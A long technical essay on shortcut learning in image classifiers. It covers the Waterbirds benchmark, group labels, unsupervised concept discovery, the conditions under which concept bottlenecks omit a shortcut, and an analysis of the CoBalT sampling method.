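# Can concepts learned without supervision leave out shortcuts?

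## Shortcuts, group labels and concepts learned without supervision

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model solves its training task using a feature other than the one it should rely on. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, because grass predicted the label "cow" in its training images. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many such failures under this term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. One was a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. It did reasonably well this way, but performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals.

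Most methods for countering shortcuts need someone to mark which training images contain the shortcut. Another proposal is to have an algorithm find recurring objects and properties in the images by itself, and then have the classifier use only those. Whether this helps depends on which objects and properties the algorithm finds.

A core feature is one that the task should rest on. A shortcut is a non-core feature that predicts the label in the training data and that a model relies on. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes shortcuts from spurious correlations, which are properties of the data and lead to shortcuts only when a model bases its decisions on them. Which features are core depends on the task. Scenery is not a core feature for classifying birds, but it is for classifying habitats. Images and labels alone do not show which features are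 core. In a toy task from Geirhos and colleagues, a network learns to tell stars from moons using training data in which both shape and position predict the label. The network cannot infer from this data that people intended it to use shape, and the one they trained used position.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced the standard test case, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They built it from two existing collections by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

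A group consists of all examples that share a class and a value of the shortcut. With label *y* and shortcut value *a*, each pair (*y*, *a*) is one group, so Waterbirds has four. The group label is the annotation that says which group an image belongs to. Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, list the number of training images in each:

| Group | Training images | Accuracy using background only | Test accuracy after ordinary training |
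|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0% | 79% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0% | 60% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 100% | 95% |

(Some well-known papers attach these four numbers to the wrong groups, with 3,498 waterbirds on water. The original paper gives waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56 images, which rules that reading out.)

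A classifier that predicts "waterbird" whenever it detects water, regardless of the bird, is right on 4,555 (3,498 + 1,057) of the 4,795 training images, an average accuracy of 95.0%. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is zero.

Real networks fall between this extreme and the intended solution. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error on the training set. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, in this way and measured 97.3% average accuracy on test images, with 60.0% on the worst group. The average is only about two points above what the background alone would give, and it hides the fact that the network misclassifies four in ten waterbirds on land. The last column of the table converts the error rates in their slides (2020) for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks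 for Group Shifts*.

Ordinary training can reach more than 60%. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, obtained 73.8% on their own version of the dataset, and Chakraborty and colleagues report 76.8%. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, reached 85.5% after searching extensively for the training settings that gave the best worst-group accuracy on validation images. A gain over ordinary training therefore means little unless the same authors tuned both models with the same care. The highest achievable accuracy may also be below 100%, since some Waterbirds images are mislabeled, as *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) points out.

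### What group labels buy, and what they cost

Methods use group labels in two main ways. The first is to change what training minimises. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group, max over *g* of E[loss | group *g*]. The algorithm keeps a weight for every group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and updates the network on the weighted loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that this does little for a large network trained to convergence, because it fits every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land, and leaves no group with any loss to reduce. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1% with both group DRO and ordinary training. With a stronger penalty on the network's weights or early stopping, group DRO reached 91.4% on the worst group of Waterbirds, against 63.7% for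 ordinary training tuned over a similar range of settings. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%.

The second way is to balance the data, either by drawing images from each group with equal probability or by discarding images until every group is the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, discarding leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images, less than 5% of the training set, but Idrissi and colleagues still got 89.1% accuracy on the worst group, slightly more than the 87.1% they got with group DRO. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. A large model can use the shortcut for the majority groups and memorise the few exceptions, and giving those exceptions more weight does not stop it from memorising them. With fewer majority images, using the shortcut no longer greatly reduces how much the model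 has to memorise.

Kirichenko and colleagues train a network in the ordinary way, then refit only its last layer on a small set in which the groups are equally large. This works because the network has usually learned the core feature as well as the shortcut, but its last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. After ordinary training alone, their bird classifier scored 73.8% on the worst group of normal test images, but 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Even a network trained without any minority images went from 38.4% to 94% with the same change.

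All of this requires group labels. In Waterbirds they are already known, because the people who made the dataset chose the background for each bird. In ordinary data somebody has to inspect the images, and Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, conclude that manual annotation is often infeasible. Annotators can also mark only the shortcuts that somebody has already noticed. Geirhos and colleagues mention networks that use high-frequency patterns almost invisible to the human eye, which an annotator would find hard to label. Each shortcut with two values also doubles the number of groups, so two classes and *k* such shortcuts make 2^(*k*+1) groups. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) lists the shrinking size of the groups among the basic limits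 of such methods.

The labels don't have to be perfect, however. Sagawa and colleagues ran group DRO on CelebA, where gender is a shortcut for predicting hair colour, but replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, against 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% with ordinary training.

Algorithms can also infer the groups. Chakraborty and colleagues compute a heatmap for each image of the pixels that drove the prediction, cluster the heatmaps, and treat the clusters as values of the shortcut. Refitting the last layer with these inferred groups gave 92.5% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds. Delzer and Bender had less success with a related clustering tool, which worked poorly with complex features and with very small minority groups. The two results are compatible, because Chakraborty and colleagues clustered the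 validation images, which in Waterbirds are far better balanced than the training images, with 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the validation set to measure the rare groups accurately, and they warn that tuning on a skewed one would probably be harder and noisier.

A method that trains without group labels still depends on them if it uses them to choose its settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose among trained models by average validation accuracy, which doesn't require group labels, worst-group accuracy averaged over four datasets dropped by between 10 and 24 points, depending on the method. Withholding the labels during training caused a smaller drop.

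### Other test sets

Five further datasets recur in the literature on shortcuts and concepts.

- Coloured MNIST consists of handwritten digits whose colour tracks the label. In the version of Chakraborty and colleagues the task is to tell digits up to four from larger ones, and colour matches the class 99% of the time. Another common version has 25% wrong labels by design, so that even a perfect reader of digits agrees with only three labels in four.
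- CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The task is to recognise blond hair, the shortcut is gender, and the smallest group is the 1,387 blond men.
- UrbanCars has 8,000 images of city and country cars with two shortcuts at once, the background and a second object beside the car. This makes eight groups.
- ImageNet-9 covers nine broad classes of the photograph collection ImageNet, with versions that place the object on a background from its own class or from a random one. The difference in accuracy measures reliance on the background.
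- Spawrious contains synthetic pictures of four dog breeds in various surroundings, made with a text-to-image model. The pairing of breed and surroundings changes between training and test.

### Concepts without concept labels

Here, a concept is a unit of a model's representation meant to stand for one thing or property that recurs across inputs, such as a beak, webbed feet or a stretch of water. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, say that concepts should also be understandable to people and directly relevant to the prediction. The relevance requirement does not exclude shortcuts, since water is highly relevant to predicting the label in the Waterbirds training set.

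Unsupervised concept learning finds such units without labels for them. There are four main families.

Slot attention summarises an image in a few vectors, called slots, which compete for its patches. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), which adapts the method to text, explains that the slots compete because attention weights are normalised across them, rather than across the inputs as in ordinary attention. If one slot takes most of the weight for a patch, little is left for the others, and ideally one slot ends up with the bird and another with the lake. Each slot describes a region of a single image, so a further step has to match similar slots across images before they amount to concepts.

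Vector quantisation is one such step. The model keeps a codebook of, say, a few hundred vectors and replaces each feature vector with the nearest entry. All patches or slots with the same entry then share a concept.

Non-negative matrix factorisation collects a trained network's activations for many image patches in a matrix *A* with no negative entries, then approximates *A* by a product *UV* of two smaller non-negative matrices. Each row of *V* is a concept, and *U* records how much of each concept every patch contains. Because the concepts can only be added together, they tend to resemble parts of a whole.

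A sparse autoencoder also works on the activations of a trained network. It maps each activation vector to a much longer one and reconstructs the original from it. A penalty or a hard limit keeps all but a few entries of the longer vector at zero. Each entry serves as a concept, which is active on the inputs whose reconstruction uses it.

In their basic forms, none of these objectives uses the class labels or information about which features are core. Sinha and Zhang describe another approach, in which the model learns its concepts while learning the task, so the class labels guide the concepts indirectly. They still call this unsupervised because nobody labels the concepts themselves. The difference matters considerably for shortcuts, because in this approach any feature that predicts the label, including the background, is useful for learning the task.

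### The concept bottleneck

A concept bottleneck is a model that computes its final prediction only from concept values. Its first part *f* turns the image *x* into concept values *c* = *f*(*x*), and its second part *g* turns these into the prediction *g*(*c*). Information that is absent from *c* therefore cannot influence the prediction.

The concepts can come from people, a language model or a discovery algorithm. In the original design, people label the concepts, and training minimises the sum of two losses, one for the class and one, with an adjustable weight, for the mismatch between *c* and the human labels. A person can also correct a wrong concept value by hand and let *g* recompute the answer. In newer versions, a language model supplies or annotates the concepts, which saves most of the labour. In the third variant, an algorithm discovers the concepts by one of the methods above,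 and training no longer includes the loss for matching human labels.

Someone who writes down the concepts for a bird classifier can leave out water and forest, but a unit named for something else may still respond to the background. Sinha and Zhang cite a study of heatmaps in which supposedly specific concepts also encoded background noise. With discovered concepts, there is no list to edit beforehand, and someone has to work out afterwards what each unit stands for.

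A bottleneck of discovered concepts thus protects the Waterbirds classifier only if the concepts contain enough information about the bird and do not also encode the background. CoBalT, the method of *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024), instead uses discovered concepts to sample images with rare concepts more often, which requires the concepts to include the background.

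## What the assumption says: enough concepts, and none for the shortcut

According to the 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a method that solves its task from unsupervised concepts assumes that the learner "detects sufficient concepts to solve the task but does not detect shortcut concepts". The survey says this of CoBalT, which uses concepts differently, but the assumption applies to any classifier that predicts from discovered concepts alone. The survey does not specify how much the concepts must contain to be sufficient, or whether a shortcut counts as undetected when no single concept represents it but several contain traces of it.

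### From omission to equal accuracy

*A* stands for the core features of an image, such as the bird's shape and plumage, *S* for the shortcut (here the background) and *Y* for the label. *C* is the full list of concept values and *Ŷ* is the classifier's prediction. The argument has three premises.

1. Bottleneck: the classifier computes its prediction from the concepts alone, *Ŷ* = *g*(*C*).
2. Sufficiency: some function *g* of the concepts gives the right label in every group, so that P(*g*(*C*) = *y* | *Y* = *y*, *S* = *s*) is close to 1 for every pair (*y*, *s*).
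3. Omission: given the core features, the concepts carry no information about the shortcut, P(*C* | *A*, *S*) = P(*C* | *A*).

Omission is equivalent to *I*(*C*; *S* | *A*) = 0, where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

From the first and third premises it follows that the classifier cannot use the shortcut:

P(*Ŷ* | *A*, *S*) = Σ P(*Ŷ* | *C* = *c*) P(*C* = *c* | *A*, *S*) = Σ P(*Ŷ* | *C* = *c*) P(*C* = *c* | *A*) = P(*Ŷ* | *A*),

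where the sums run over all concept values *c*. The first equality holds because the prediction depends on the image only through the concepts, and the second is omission. A bird with given core features therefore has the same chance of correct classification on water as on land.

This derivation doesn't use sufficiency, and without it the accuracies can be equal but low. Suppose the only concept has the same value for every image. It leaves out the background completely, but the best a classifier can do is answer "landbird" every time. That answer is correct for 76.8% of the Waterbirds training images but wrong for every waterbird, whatever the background.

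The second premise refers to every group because the usual definition of sufficiency is too weak here. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) calls a representation sufficient if it contains as much information about the label as the image does. If every waterbird in the data were on water and every landbird on land, the background alone would meet this definition. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2021) uses "sufficient" in a causal sense that already excludes such cases. It calls a representation non-spurious if its features are sufficient causes of the label. A dog's face qualifies because its presence determines the label "dog", but grass does not, however well it predicts that label.

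A classifier can be equally accurate for the same bird on either background and still be less accurate for one group of a class than for another. This would happen if the waterbirds on land were harder to recognise than the other waterbirds. It matters little in Waterbirds, where the background depends on the class and not on the individual bird, but it could matter in CelebA if the blond men tend to have darker hair than the blond women.

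Real concepts will satisfy omission only approximately. Processing data cannot add information to it (the data processing inequality), so *I*(*Ŷ*; *S* | *A*) is at most *I*(*C*; *S* | *A*). A small leak in the concepts therefore allows only a small leak in the predictions. However, even a leak of a small fraction of a bit can come with a large drop in accuracy on a rare group. Suppose 5% of waterbirds are on land, and a classifier recognises 97% of the waterbirds on water but only 75% of those on land. If all waterbirds are otherwise alike, its predictions carry only about 0.02 bits about their background.

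The derivation also does not guarantee that a concept stays the same when the background of an individual image is replaced. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) formalises the requirement that changing an irrelevant part of an input should leave the prediction unchanged. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) proves that this requirement implies conditional independence but does not follow from it. For example, suppose a concept is active when a bird faces left on water or right on land, and half the birds on each background face each way. The concept is active for half the images on each background, so it satisfies omission, but replacing the background always switches it on or off.

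If a second concept records which way the bird faces, the two together reveal the background exactly, though neither does so alone. The concepts therefore have to leave out the shortcut when taken together, and checking them one at a time can miss a leak.

### Why omission is conditional on the core features

Requiring instead that the concepts carry no information at all about the background would rule out good concepts in correlated data. Suppose one concept tells waterbirds from landbirds perfectly and contains nothing else. Someone who knows only its value can guess the background of a Waterbirds training image correctly 95% of the time, compared with 74% for always guessing land, because the type of bird predicts the background.

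Requiring full independence would also contradict sufficiency. If *C* were independent of *S*, every prediction computed from *C* would be too. The correct labels are not independent of *S*, so no such prediction could always be correct. Achille and Soatto avoid this conflict by counting something as a nuisance only if it is independent of the label. They prove that, if the image determines the label, a sufficient representation is invariant to nuisances exactly when it is minimal, meaning it keeps as little information about the image as possible. A background that matches the class 95% of the time is not a nuisance in their sense, so this result does not apply to it directly.

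Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, drop the requirement that factors be independent. In their fruit example, a unit that encodes only shape still makes yellow likely when the shape is a banana. They therefore call a unit invariant if it provides no further information about other factors or nuisances once the factor it is meant to encode is known. Omitting a shortcut can be defined the same way, with the core features as the known factor. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) names the two sources of information that this definition separates. Imputation is what the task label already reveals about an attribute, and conditional leakage is what a representation adds to that. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes a corresponding measurement, which compares how well an attribute can be predicted from a baseline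 alone and from the baseline together with the representation.

He et al. condition on the label *Y* rather than on the core features *A*. Labels are easier to obtain, but conditioning on them can give a different result. Suppose that geese stand on grass more often than gulls do. A concept that separates geese from gulls then carries information about the background among waterbirds, even if it responds only to the bird. The concept therefore appears to leak when we condition on the label, although it does not when we condition on the core features.

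Concepts can be sufficient and still satisfy the conditional form of omission. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) includes a lemma showing that, when the image fully determines the label, the minimal sufficient representations are the sufficient ones that are independent of the image given the label. One example is a single concept that equals the correct label, which solves the task and contains nothing about the background beyond what the label implies. A learner without labels has no direct way to arrive at that concept. Concepts can also record the bird's pose or the brightness of the picture and still satisfy omission, so long as these do not reveal the background.

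The omission condition constrains the concepts only where similar birds appear on both backgrounds. If the background matched the class in every image, the core features would determine the background, and any set of concepts would satisfy the condition, even one that recorded only the background. In Waterbirds, the background doesn't match the class in 240 of the 4,795 training images, and whether the condition holds depends on how the concepts respond to those images. If it holds for every pairing of bird and background, it still holds when the pairings become more or less common, because the function that computes the concepts stays the same. It guarantees nothing about kinds of background absent from the data.

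### Three strengths of omission

Saying that concepts leave out a shortcut can mean that no concept stands for it, that a linear probe cannot read it from the concepts, or that the concepts contain no information about it. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read an attribute from a representation using only a weighted sum of the representation's values. The derivation above requires that the concepts contain no information about the shortcut once the core features are known.

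Having no concept dedicated to the shortcut guarantees little, as a small example shows. Let *a* be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, let *s* be +1 for water and −1 for land, and let two concepts have the values *c*₁ = *a* + *s* and *c*₂ = *a* − *s*.

| Image | *c*₁ | *c*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 2 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | 0 | 2 |
| Landbird on water | 0 | −2 |
| Landbird on land | −2 | 0 |

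Neither concept stands for the background, since each responds just as strongly to the bird. But half the difference between them is exactly *s*, so a linear probe can recover the background without error, and the last layer of a classifier could do the same. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a guide to evaluating concept bottlenecks, includes a purity score that compares how well the two best-matching concepts agree with a given property. If the four groups are equally common, *c*₁ and *c*₂ agree with the background equally well, so the gap is zero. A small gap can therefore mean that a property is spread over several concepts rather than missing.

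Concepts with human labels have a similar problem. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that the usual training objective rewards a unit for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for encoding other things. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire image. A "webbed feet" unit might take the value 0.9 on water and 0.8 on land, and a classifier could use the difference. Rounding both values to 1 would remove this particular leak, and some versions of the concept bottleneck pass on only yes-or-no values.

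*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as a concept value carrying more information about the label than the true concept does. The extra information can concern a core feature rather than a shortcut, as when a "beak" unit also responds to webbed feet.

The intermediate form of omission corresponds to linear guardedness, which *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing attributes from representations, defines. A representation linearly guards an attribute if no linear predictor of the attribute does better than the best constant guess, under any convex loss. For an attribute with two values, this is equivalent to the average representation being the same for both values. To count as omission, this condition has to hold among images with the same core features.

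The difference between the conditional and unconditional versions matters here too. He and colleagues prove that a representation with any linear signal about the task cannot satisfy both when the label and the attribute are associated. To see why, let *m*₁ be the average representation of waterbirds and *m*₀ that of landbirds, and suppose that neither depends on the background. In the Waterbirds training set, waterbirds make up 85% of the images with water but only 2% of those with land. The average representations for water and for land therefore differ by about 0.84 × (*m*₁ − *m*₀). This difference is zero only if *m*₁ = *m*₀, in which case a linear classifier cannot tell the birds apart.

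He and colleagues observed the consequences in chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which is strongly associated with that diagnosis. They removed the attribute from the representations with the method from *LEACE*, which does not take the diagnosis into account. Across all patients, detecting the tube from the edited representations worked less well than guessing it from the diagnosis alone. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube could still be detected.

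Even within groups of identical birds, a linear probe can fail to predict the background from a concept that fully determines it. Suppose a concept is always 0 on land, and is +1 or −1 with equal probability on water. Its average is 0 on both backgrounds, so no linear predictor beats a constant guess. But its absolute value is 0 on land and 1 on water, and a network with one hidden layer can compute that.

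This gap also appears in practice. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) examined text representations from which earlier methods had supposedly erased gender. A nonlinear classifier could still separate the genders within each profession, even where the erasure method was nonlinear too. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) therefore adds nonlinear probes to its linear ones, and presents its results as improvements at a given level of linear leakage, not as complete removal.

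The weaker guarantee is not enough in general, even if the final classifier is itself linear. With the concept that is 0 on land and ±1 on water, a linear classifier with its threshold at 0.5 responds to half the images on water and to none on land. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, the predictions of a two-class classifier reveal nothing about the guarded attribute. With more than two classes, the predictions can reveal the attribute completely, even if the classifier is log-linear, the standard kind of final layer.

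*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the general reason. It defines information by what a particular family of predictors can extract, and shows that computation can increase this usable information, which violates the data processing inequality. So if the concepts contain no information about the shortcut in the ordinary sense, neither do the predictions. But a linear probe that cannot read the shortcut from the concepts may still be able to read it from the predictions.

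### Enough, but not necessary

Leaving the shortcut out of the concepts is enough to keep a classifier from using it, but a classifier can also ignore a shortcut that the concepts include. The concepts *c*₁ and *c*₂ above add up to 2*a* because the background cancels out. A classifier that uses only this sum is right in every group.

Refitting a network's last layer on group-balanced data works in much the same way. The background stays in the representation, but the new layer gives it little weight. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* lists a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 91.8% for this method, against 62.6% for ordinary training. Without group labels to balance the data, however, the bottleneck itself does not stop a classifier from relying on a shortcut that the concepts contain and that helps predict the training labels.

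High worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the concepts omit the shortcut. Nor does low accuracy prove that they include it, since they may lack information about the bird. Both premises can also fail together. Sinha and Zhang describe a model that learned concepts from dashboard-camera images without concept labels. Its concepts mostly captured background features and missed red lights and stop lights, which mattered more.

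If the concepts do not fully determine the label, that can even cause them to include the shortcut. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega trace leakage to such incomplete sets of concepts. If training also rewards correct labels, predictions can improve when the concept values encode other information that predicts the label, such as the background in Waterbirds.

### Coverage, the opposite requirement

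Coverage means that a single concept *C*ⱼ is enough to recover the shortcut, so that *S* = *h*(*C*ⱼ) for some function *h*, at least for nearly all images. Coverage and omission cannot both hold when similar birds appear on both backgrounds, but both can fail. Both fail for the pair *c*₁ and *c*₂, which together reveal the background, though neither does so alone because each can be 0 on water or on land.

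CoBalT relies on coverage because it balances the training data over its concepts. It then trains a separate classifier on the images, so the concepts need not be sufficient for the task. Its vector quantisation replaces the details of a bird's shape and appearance with broader types. This could harm a classifier that used only the concepts, but the separate classifier still receives the full image.

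A third approach is to discover concepts, identify the ones that represent the shortcut, and delete them before training the final classifier. This combines the requirements, since the method must isolate the shortcut and leave the remaining concepts free of it.

| Use of the concepts | Input to the final classifier | Sufficiency | Omission | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict from all of them | Concepts only | Needed | Needed for the guarantee | Incompatible with the guarantee |
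| Delete shortcut concepts, predict from the rest | Remaining concepts | Needed of the rest | Needed of the rest for the guarantee | Needed before deletion |
| Balance the training data over them (CoBalT) | Whole image | Not needed | Must fail | Needed |

Success with one of these approaches is therefore not evidence for the assumption behind another. If balancing over a set of concepts makes a classifier rely less on the background, this suggests that the concepts include the background, and a classifier that predicted from all of them could still use it.

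## CoBalT: a method that needs the shortcut to be found

CoBalT ("concept balancing technique") is the best-known method that uses discovered concepts to counter shortcuts. Arefin, Zhang and colleagues presented it in *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. One network learns which concepts recur in the training images, without using the class labels. A separate classifier then learns the task from the images themselves, and the concepts determine only how often it trains on each image.

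### Stage 1: building a dictionary of concepts

The concept learner has two networks with the same structure, a student and a teacher. For each training image, the algorithm makes two randomly cropped and altered copies and gives one to each network. Gradient descent trains the student. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so they change more slowly and give the student a stable target.

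Both networks process an image in three steps.

1. An encoder turns the image into a grid of patch vectors, and a smaller network shortens each of these to 32 numbers. The encoder is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.
2. Four slots compete for the patches. The share of patch *j* that goes to slot *i* is *A*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢ·*y*ⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ·*y*ⱼ/τ), where *s*ᵢ is the slot's vector and *y*ⱼ the patch's, both scaled to length one. A small τ makes the competition sharper. The slot's summary of the image, *z*ᵢ, is the sum of the patch vectors weighted by these shares.
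3. The network compares each summary with the entries of a concept dictionary, which is a list of *K* vectors that start out random. The teacher assigns each summary to the nearest entry. The student instead gives every entry a probability, which is higher the closer the entry is.

The student minimises the sum of three losses.

- The attention loss is the cross-entropy between the teacher's and the student's division of the image into slots. It covers only patches that appear in both copies.
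- The contrastive loss rewards the student when its version of a slot resembles the teacher's version of the same slot more than it resembles the teacher's other slots. This discourages several slots from describing the same thing.
- The dictionary loss is −Σᵢ log *p*(*k*ᵢ), where *k*ᵢ is the entry that the teacher chose for slot *i* and *p*(*k*ᵢ) is the probability that the student gave it. If the teacher matches the lake to entry 5, the student should do the same for its own copy of the image.

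The first two losses come from earlier work on slots, and Arefin and colleagues added the third. After each batch, every dictionary entry moves towards the teacher's summaries that were nearest to it. All three losses would be low if every slot in every image matched the same entry, but the dictionary would then be useless. The differences between student and teacher, such as the slower weights and the all-or-nothing assignment, are meant to prevent this.

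After this stage, each image has up to four concepts. All images that share a concept form a cluster, whatever their class. A photograph of a gull on a lake might belong to one cluster for the water and another for the bird's body.

### Stage 2: balancing the training images

The classifier is a new network, and its input is the whole image. To fill each place in a training batch, the algorithm picks one of the *K* clusters with equal probability, then picks a class within the cluster, and finally draws a random image of that class from the cluster. If cluster *c* contains *n*(*c*, *y*) images of class *y*, the probability of picking that class is

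*p*(*y* | *c*) = *n*(*c*, *y*)^(−λ) / Σ *n*(*c*, *y*′)^(−λ),

where the sum runs over the classes *y*′ in the cluster and λ is a setting called the sampling factor. Small clusters therefore appear as often as large ones, and classes that are rare within a cluster appear more often than they otherwise would. The stated aim is to represent concepts evenly and, where possible, to represent the classes evenly within each concept.

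CoBalT is not a concept bottleneck, because its classifier never receives the concepts. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless lists it among the discovery algorithms that concept bottlenecks rely on. Its first stage could supply concepts to a bottleneck, but the published method discards them once the classifier is trained.

CoBalT also depends on finding the shortcut. Arefin and colleagues illustrate their method with two Waterbirds concepts, both of which are backgrounds. They interpret one as trees or bamboo and the other as water. They also mention land and sky as typical concepts.

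Without such concepts, the sampling could not weaken the shortcut. Suppose the clusters reflected only the birds, so that among birds of the same class the background did not affect which clusters an image belonged to. The algorithm draws at random from the images of the chosen class in the chosen cluster. It might change the ratio of landbirds to waterbirds, but 95% of the landbirds it drew would still be on land and 95% of the waterbirds on water, as in the original data.

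### The sampling rule on ideal clusters

The sampling rule itself has an unexpected property. Suppose the dictionary had exactly two entries, water and land, and every Waterbirds image belonged to the correct one. The water cluster would contain 184 landbirds and 1,057 waterbirds. With λ = 1, the probability of picking the landbird class there would be

(1/184) / (1/184 + 1/1057) = 1057/1241 ≈ 85%.

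But waterbirds make up 85% of this cluster, so the rule would reverse the class ratio rather than equalise it. Equal shares would require λ = 0. Arefin and colleagues use λ = 2 for Waterbirds, which raises the share of landbirds in the water cluster to 97%. The table gives the resulting share of each group in the training batches.

| | Original training set | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
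| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 25% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 25% | 42.6% | 48.5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 25% | 49.2% | 50.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 25% | 7.4% | 1.5% |
| Background matches class | 95.0% | 50% | 8.2% | 1.5% |

With λ = 2, a classifier could be right on 98.5% of the training draws by predicting "landbird" whenever it detected water and "waterbird" whenever it detected land. We expect it would learn this reversed shortcut and fail on the two largest groups in the original data.

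The formula comes from SPARE, which Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*. SPARE gives each image a weight of *n*^(−λ), where *n* is the number of images in its cluster. The whole cluster then has a weight of *n* × *n*^(−λ) = *n*^(1−λ), which is the same for all clusters when λ = 1. CoBalT applies the formula to a whole class within a cluster, so the weight is not multiplied by *n*, and λ = 1 in CoBalT has the effect of λ = 2 in SPARE. Arefin and colleagues nevertheless use 1 as the default, as SPARE does. They raise it to 2 if the clusters are poorly separated according to the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points are to their own cluster than to the next one. This gave λ = 2 for Waterbirds and UrbanCars and λ = 1 for the other datasets.

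CoBalT's classifier does not fail on any group of Waterbirds, as the results below show. This may be because the released code uses a different rule from the printed one. It may also be because CoBalT finds concepts for the birds as well as the backgrounds, so the real clusters differ from the ideal ones. Suppose there were four clusters, one for water, one for land and two for parts that every bird has, such as a head and a body. The last two would each contain all 4,795 images, and balancing them would not change the backgrounds within each class. The background would then match the class in about 48% of draws with λ = 2 and in 72% with λ = 0. Reversing the ratio in the background clusters can therefore compensate for the clusters that keep the shortcut, but the rule does not ensure that the two effects cancel.

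### Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and coloured MNIST

Accuracy on the worst group changes during training, so the results depend on when training stops. Arefin and colleagues compare three stopping points: where accuracy on validation images is highest on average, on the worst of the groups that CoBalT infers, or on the worst of the groups labelled by people. Each inferred group contains all images with the same class and concept, so three classes and two concepts make six groups.

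| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6% | 47.7% | 0.0% |
| MaskTune | 86.4% | 78.0% | – |
| ULA | 86.1% | 86.5% | 75.1% |
| XRM | 86.1% | 89.8% | 70.5% |
| CoBalT, selected by average accuracy | 90.6% | 81.1% | 74.5% |
| CoBalT, selected by inferred groups | 89.0% | 89.2% | 73.5% |
| CoBalT, selected by human group labels | 90.6% | 88.0% | 79.0% |

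The three competing methods also work without group labels. MaskTune hides the parts of each image that a first network relied on most, so further training has to use other parts. ULA treats the predictions of a self-supervised model as an estimate of the bias and corrects the classifier's outputs for that bias during training. XRM trains two networks on separate halves of the data and infers the groups from the mistakes each network makes on the other's half.

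This version of coloured MNIST has five classes of two digits each, and 99.5% of the training images in each class have that class's colour. Garg and colleagues report only about 13 training images for each pairing of a class with another colour. On test images whose colour is unrelated to the class, ordinary training averages 20.1% accuracy, about the same as guessing. CoBalT averages 96%, but its accuracy on the worst group is more than 20 points lower.

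These gains suggest that the clusters contain information about the shortcuts, because balancing the classes alone barely helps. With class balancing alone, Yang and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 62.8% on Waterbirds, 46.1% on CelebA and 0% on coloured MNIST. But the evidence is indirect, because Arefin and colleagues do not report how closely the clusters match the true backgrounds. They show only example images from the clusters, and heatmaps in which the classifier attends more to the bird.

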